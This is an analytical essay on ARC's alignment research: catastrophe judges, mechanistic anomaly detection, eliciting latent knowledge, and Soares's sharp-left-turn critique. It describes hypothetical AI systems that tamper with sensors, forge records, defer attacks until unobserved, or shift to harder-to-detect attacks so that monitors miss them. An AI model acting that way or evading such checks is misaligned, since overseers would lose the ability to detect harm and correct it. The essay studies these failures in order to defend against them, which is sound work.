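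Christiano proposed asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. The investigation is hypothetical, so it can be one that would be far too expensive to carry out. The timing matters because a model might tamper with a vault at noon and finish forging the records by one o'clock. An audit at half past twelve would find the diamond missing, but one the next day would find nothing wrong. Christiano thought reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what he wanted, and that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

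### Harm that no investigation would find

Even a very small chance of finding the harm can be useful. ARC suggested that even a robber skilled at tampering might get caught once in a trillion attempts, and that developers could train a vault system to make detectable tampering less likely. This training would not require any examples of sophisticated tampering.

This works only if the judge wrongly flags harmless plans even less often than it catches the theft. Suppose an investigation would expose a theft once in a trillion times, and would wrongly find one in an honest plan once in a thousand trillion times. The theft then scores a thousand times higher than the honest plan. If the investigation would instead wrongly find a theft once in a million times, both plans score about one in a million, and the scores no longer distinguish them. ARC acknowledged that C might misjudge some harmless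 actions often enough to cause this.

If an investigation has no chance of exposing the harm, the estimate gives no warning. Christiano conceded that his questions about investigations were "far from bulletproof" for this reason. When a model takes over in a way that people would not notice even if they looked, developers have to refer to the causes of their observations, not only to the observations. ARC's 2022 post began with this problem.

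Training makes this limit more serious. Leaving false alarms aside, the score is a product:

P(harm that C detects) = P(harm) × P(C detects it, given harm)

A model can improve its score by a factor of ten either by becoming ten times less likely to attack or by switching to attacks that are ten times harder to detect. The score therefore rewards the dangerous change as much as the safe one.

ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection. According to *Competing with sampling*, developers would first make C good enough that M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then explain why C usually outputs 0 in training, and build an anomaly detector A that outputs 1 when C outputs 0 for an unusual reason. Training would minimise

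E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

so M would be penalised both for outcomes that look catastrophic and for outcomes that look safe for the wrong reason. This would bring back the need for a clean reference set and for a way to compare reasons. ARC's 2026 overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan, but it is optional only if developers have a judge that M cannot fool.

ARC has spent little time on building a judge of outcomes. In 2024 it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a catastrophe than at specifying a catastrophe whose probability was worth estimating, so it worked on estimation first. The 2026 overview describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the plan. One unsolved technical problem in that part is how to reward a model for making the world better rather than for persuading its user that the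 world is better.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that terms such as "catastrophe detector" and "reward function" conceal the hardest part of alignment. By the time researchers have one to reason about rigorously, someone has already decided what counts as failure. The criticism does not apply to chess, and it has less force for outcomes that almost everyone would recognise as failures, such as the death of everyone on Earth, than for manipulation or a justified departure from instructions.

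According to Christiano, ARC is working on computations, where a question has an exact meaning, and will then turn to things that people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. He expects the philosophically tangled part to come after that, when ARC needs to refer to something like "the presence of a diamond" as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. He had some thoughts about why this should work, but said they were far from a complete story.

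## How much of a theory of agency is still needed

To use mechanistic anomaly detection, people must choose which behaviour to explain, which examples to trust, which part of the system to examine, how to treat a flag, and how finely to distinguish between reasons for the behaviour. The proposal avoids a theory of agency only if they can make these choices without first working out what it means for a system to believe, want or intend something.

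### Five choices

A developer can define the behaviour to be explained as a number computed from the model's output, without any idea of what the model believes. One of ARC's proposed test cases is a program that turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, followed by a network that detects squares near the centre. The network usually fires because some of the bits made the program draw a square, but occasionally because four unrelated lines happen to form one. ARC wanted a method that could tell these cases apart, even though nothing in the program or the network resembles a belief about squares.

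Choosing which behaviour to explain is harder for a system that acts than for one that forecasts. Christiano's best guess was to train such a system to answer questions about the consequences of its plans, and to use anomaly detection to keep the answers honest. The behaviour to explain might be that the answers are coherent. In training they are coherent because the world is, whereas a deceptive system's answers might be coherent because it chooses them to avoid looking incoherent. A program can check coherence without referring to beliefs. But coherence is worth explaining only because honest answers normally reflect what the system expects to happen, so the choice still depends on an informal concept of belief, even though the definition doesn't include one.

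Developers can often choose trusted examples by checking outcomes. They can see whether the diamond is in the vault without knowing what the system was trying to do. Intent starts to matter when an example contains an error. Suppose 2 percent of a predictor's forecasts are wrong, and one in twenty of those errors is deliberate. The deliberate errors make up 0.1 percent of all forecasts. To remove only those, developers would have to tell lies from mistakes, which is what they hoped to avoid. They could instead discard every wrong forecast, which requires no concept of intent but also removes ordinary mistakes from the reference set. If those mistakes have different causes from correct forecasts, the detector may later flag them as anomalies, producing false alarms on up to 1.9 percent of outputs.

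Xu told Filan that he wanted to look for anomalies in why the AI thought an action was a good one. This description relies on ideas of thinking and choosing, but engineers can do without them if they build the system from separate parts, as in the vault. For a single trained network, Xu assumed that developers already know how to divide it up, and he called such assumptions very unrealistic. Without them, developers need at least a working account of what makes one piece of computation a plan and another an evaluation, which is a small part of a theory of agency.

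How developers should treat a flag depends on whether they can do without the flagged plan. If they have many candidate plans, they can discard every flagged one without finding out what was wrong with it. If they have to decide whether to approve a particular plan, an inspector can examine what it would do without considering the system's goals. Retraining is more difficult. A model that no longer attacks on day 50 may have lost its goal or only postponed the attack. Developers could tell which if they could read the model's goals. If ARC's broader plan works, they could also tell without a concept of goals, by estimating what the model would do on day 70.

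The remaining choice, how finely to divide reasons, is the hardest to make without a concept of agency. The detector tries every sub-explanation, coarse or fine, that covers enough of the reference set, but someone still has to decide what counts as a sub-explanation. Allowing too many could cause false alarms, and Christiano listed limiting their number among the problems that ARC might fail to solve.

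Suppose a network computes 10,000 intermediate results that never changed on the reference set. In ordinary use, each of them changes on one input in 100,000, independently of the others, and affects the output when it does. If the detector may replace any of them with a constant, the share of ordinary outputs that it flags is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

To reduce this, developers could exclude most of the 10,000 results from the search. They would want to keep the one that records whether the model could get away with an attack, and to recognise it they would need some idea of what such a judgement looks like inside a network. They might avoid this with a general rule, such as letting the detector hold a result constant only if it influences many later steps. But the current year also influences many later steps, and nobody has found a rule that keeps the dangerous results and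 drops the harmless ones.

### The case that the method avoids agency

ARC's concepts apply to things that nobody would call agents. The anomaly detector compares explanations, and an explanation can be of why a determinant is zero, why a composite number passes a primality test, or why a square detector fires at four stray lines. The detector outputs a score, and no step in calculating it uses the concept of deception. Christiano made the same point about the word "trying" when a reader asked him about chess programs.

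When ARC's researchers use the language of agency, they look for a statistical substitute. ARC's 2026 overview describes mechanistic analysis as breaking a big, terrifying object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". It suggests making this precise by requiring that each piece be simple and that the pieces be uncorrelated as far as a smart observer with limited computing power can judge. Parts of a network that worked together to fool someone would have to be correlated. An analysis that accounted for every correlation would therefore cover conspiracies without defining them, though it would also cover many innocent correlations.

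Researchers also use the idea of agency when they test a design. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC would still check a proposed loss against difficult cases, such as a schemer that pursues a low loss only as a means of taking over. An informal description of such cases is enough for this check, which doesn't require a theory of agency.

This is a strong argument about the detector as a program but a weaker one about what its outputs mean, because ARC wants to use them to infer what a model knows.

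### An implicit theory of knowledge

ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, so a solution based on explanations needs to link explanations to knowledge. Christiano defended such a link against Kumar in the comments on ARC's 2022 post. He argued that if every small argument that explains a model's behaviour on the reference set still applies on a new input, the model does not know that anything odd is happening there.

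This rule is a partial theory of knowledge. It implies that a model lacks a piece of knowledge if every argument still applies to the new input. If some argument fails, the model may or may not have that knowledge, so a false alarm does not refute the rule. Refuting it would take a case in which the model knew about the tampering even though every argument still applied.

Kumar complained that ARC had made such a case impossible by definition. Christiano replied that people could look for one using the everyday sense of "know", look for undetectable tampering without mentioning knowledge, or test a finished method on known tampering. He thought such tests would provide much stronger evidence than most alignment approaches can offer, because he saw no reason for the method to fail specifically around human level.

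He compared Kumar's complaint to finding the last step of a three-step plan hard to judge before knowing how the first one went.

These replies show that the claim could turn out to be false, and a hypothetical case gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose developers train a network to predict both camera footage and auxiliary data that people cannot read. ARC expected to need such data in its own test cases so that the network would learn how its environment works. To predict the footage, the network uses a simple rule that a bright object on the pedestal stays there. To predict the auxiliary data, it models the robber in detail. On a new input, the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The prediction of the auxiliary data depends on the theft, so the network knows about it in the everyday sense. But the prediction of the footage comes from the usual rule, and every explanation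 of that prediction still applies.

Christiano's claim holds if "behaviour" includes everything the network predicts, since an explanation of both the footage and the auxiliary data might well fail during the theft. By ARC's standard, then, what a model knows depends on which behaviour someone chose to explain. With that broader definition, developers would also have to work out which of the network's other outputs relate to the diamond, and they cannot read those outputs.

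Real networks may be organised in this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents the varied appearances of one thing as a single direction in its activations. It understands the state of the world when it learns how such features are in fact connected and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it relies on a compact circuit that connects facts instead of memorising them. The paper adds that models, unlike people, use quite different mechanisms in parallel. The predictor in the vault could therefore track the theft for one purpose and ignore it for another.

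A graded account like this one might eventually replace ARC's rule. It would still be much less than a theory of agency, because it describes a model's understanding without needing to describe its goals.

### Which differences matter to people

Even a complete account of what a model knows would not settle which of the model's distinctions matter. In 2026 a commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that no fact inside a model could settle this. On this view, alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. There are infinitely many accurate ways to simplify a network's computation, for instance to predict its outputs or to recover its algorithms, but nothing in the weights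 determines which simplification separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

The commenter compared the problem to judging whether an employee did what a manager intended. That depends on whether the manager was mistaken, whether the employee could have asked, whether changed circumstances justified doing something else, and how the result affected other people. The commenter doubted that "what the manager wanted" could be defined in general.

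The premise seems right, but ARC does not try to work out from the weights what is relevant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well-defined. Facts about the network can answer that part of the question, and people supply the rest by choosing the observations and the trusted examples. A network might distinguish thousands of ways for a diamond to appear on camera. By collecting cases in which the diamond is really there, people mark some of those ways as acceptable without having to describe them. Christiano similarly thought that an explanation of a chess program might let someone extract the rules of chess, to the extent that they had a precise question that the rules answered.

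But examples do not settle how to extend a category to new cases, and Christiano's plan to identify a diamond as the cause of what people observe is still incomplete. Another reader asked how anyone would know whether a mechanism labelled "diamond" tracked diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who labelled the training data. The reader had run a small experiment on logical implications between equations, verified by a proof checker and written in various formal and natural-language versions. A probe recovered the right label well within one version but did little better than chance on other versions with similar meanings, apparently because it had learned something about the format.

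The commenter who raised the objection accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system had read data it should not have or taken an irreversible action without confirmation. Whether a diamond is in a vault is another such property. A set of trusted examples is unlikely to capture something broader, such as what a manager wanted, but a theory of what AI systems want would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is in describing human purposes.

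### Soares and the sharp left turn

MIRI's criticism of ELK was more about how AI systems gain abilities. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) asked whether several research plans dealt with what he called the sharp left turn, a hypothetical point at which a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways.

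Soares saw two problems for a reporter that developers train alongside the main network. First, the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as human technological knowledge has accumulated in culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the system quickly through more training. Second, the system might invent concepts that the reporter could not interpret. Soares imagined that someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution might come to understand the visual cortex quite well and still be lost when one species began to reason about topology. A reporter capable enough to keep up would have taken a sharp left turn itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest.

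Christiano replied in the comments that this was too vague to be useful. He wanted to know what the system would be computing when the reporter failed. He suggested four sources of new abilities: a search that the network runs internally, competition among patterns of thought inside it, reasoning about how to think better, and new algorithms that it designs. He wrote that some of these were real problems, but none seemed to change the task fundamentally. He also rejected the idea that the reporter is a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind. ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it.

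John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suspected that Christiano was assuming away the hard part, which might be finding a faithful concrete version of the problem. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant specific stories about how a plan fails, which need not be formal. He could tell such stories about deceptive alignment, but not about the sharp left turn. He added that existing proposals all failed for more basic reasons, so nobody had arrived at the idea of a sharp left turn by noticing a pattern in how proposals fail.

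Another commenter, writing as one of the ELK researchers, said they had never planned to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because it might not know. They wanted answers only to a narrow set of questions, enough to judge how good an action's consequences would be. This reply is the most relevant to agency because it shows that ARC was not relying on asking models about their own intentions even before it turned to anomaly detection.

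Soares wrote four months before ARC's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, and his argument applies somewhat differently to that method. A reporter might keep answering questions after it could no longer interpret the network. An anomaly detector would be more likely to flag nearly everything, because a network that had invented new concepts would be using new mechanisms. Developers would learn that something had changed, but not which of the new reasoning was dangerous. The detector could also miss the change. If the explanation described the network only as something that learns from what it reads, it might cover the new reasoning as well as the old, and the detector would not flag it. Whether the detector would warn of a sharp left turn therefore depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between reasons for the network's behavior.

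### What a finished theory of agency would settle

MIRI's argument for working out the concepts first implies that someone with a finished theory of agency would make the five choices better. The theory would help with each choice but not completely settle any.

| Choice | What the theory would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour to explain | Which outputs a hidden aim would have to distort | Which outcomes people care about |
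| Which examples to trust | A way to tell lies from mistakes | Whether the diamond was really in the vault |
| Which part to examine | A test for whether a computation is a plan, a forecast or an evaluation | How to find these parts efficiently in a large network |
| How to treat a flag | Whether retraining removed an aim or only delayed an attack | Whether people want the new behaviour |
| How finely to divide reasons | The level at which "I could succeed now" is a single judgement | Whether a compact explanation exists at that level |

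The last row matters most because developers have the least guidance there without the theory. But existing formal accounts of agency could not fill it in. Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both start from variables that someone has already chosen, so their accounts assume the division into parts that an anomaly detector needs. A theory that also explained how to find the right variables in a trained network would solve much of ARC's problem of explanation.

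Mechanistic anomaly detection may need a theory of concepts more than a theory of agents. Soares welcomed Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that objective facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful. If the hypothesis were true, people could hope to understand even an alien mind's concepts, which would help with Kumar's worry about a predictor whose notion of a diamond differs from a human's. Soares doubted the hypothesis but thought the research was at least aimed at the real problem.

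He also supported interpretability research, but expected it to solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the system was unusually easy to aim, and people understood it well enough to aim it. He was no more optimistic about theory. A few researchers with MIRI's support were studying poorly understood aspects of cognition, and he estimated that at the previous decade's pace, such work would take a century to produce enough understanding of minds to align them. So even if MIRI is right that a finished theory would help, developers would still have to make the five choices without one.

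### Unnecessary, postponed or hidden

The detector program does not need a theory of agency. People plausibly don't need one either to detect sensor tampering in a system built from separate parts, if they can check the trusted examples by looking and can tolerate rejecting every flagged plan. They need facts about diamonds and cameras, and perhaps a theory of how to refer to a diamond, but they do not need to know the system's goals.

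Another position is that ARC has only postponed the philosophy, but that is truer of two other questions than of agency. Christiano says ARC has postponed the question of how to refer to the hidden causes of observations. ARC's overview also leaves for later the question of what to align a model to. It expects the answer to be a mathematically defined function, however slow to compute, that scores the model's outputs or states of the world. Neither an account of reference nor such a function would be a theory of what the model believes or intends, and the overview's five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI include no such theory.

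The remaining position is that people rely on an unstated concept of agency when they choose the grain, meaning which of a network's intermediate results the detector may hold constant. The worked examples of deceptive alignment support this view. In both Xu's day-50 program and the toy version of the paperclip predictor, someone who already understood the scheme had divided the reasoning at the point where the agent decides. The detector's success in these examples therefore does not show that a general rule would find that point in a trained network.

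Once researchers have a working notion of explanation, they could test whether mechanistic anomaly detection needs a theory of agency. They would settle the rule for distinguishing reasons using only circuits, number theory and other things without aims, then apply it unchanged to models that a separate team had trained to defect in ways unknown to the researchers. If the detector caught the defections without constant false alarms, a theory of agency would be unnecessary, at least for models like those. If the researchers had to adjust the rule after finding out where each model made its decision, the method would still rely on a theory of agency, contained in those adjustments.
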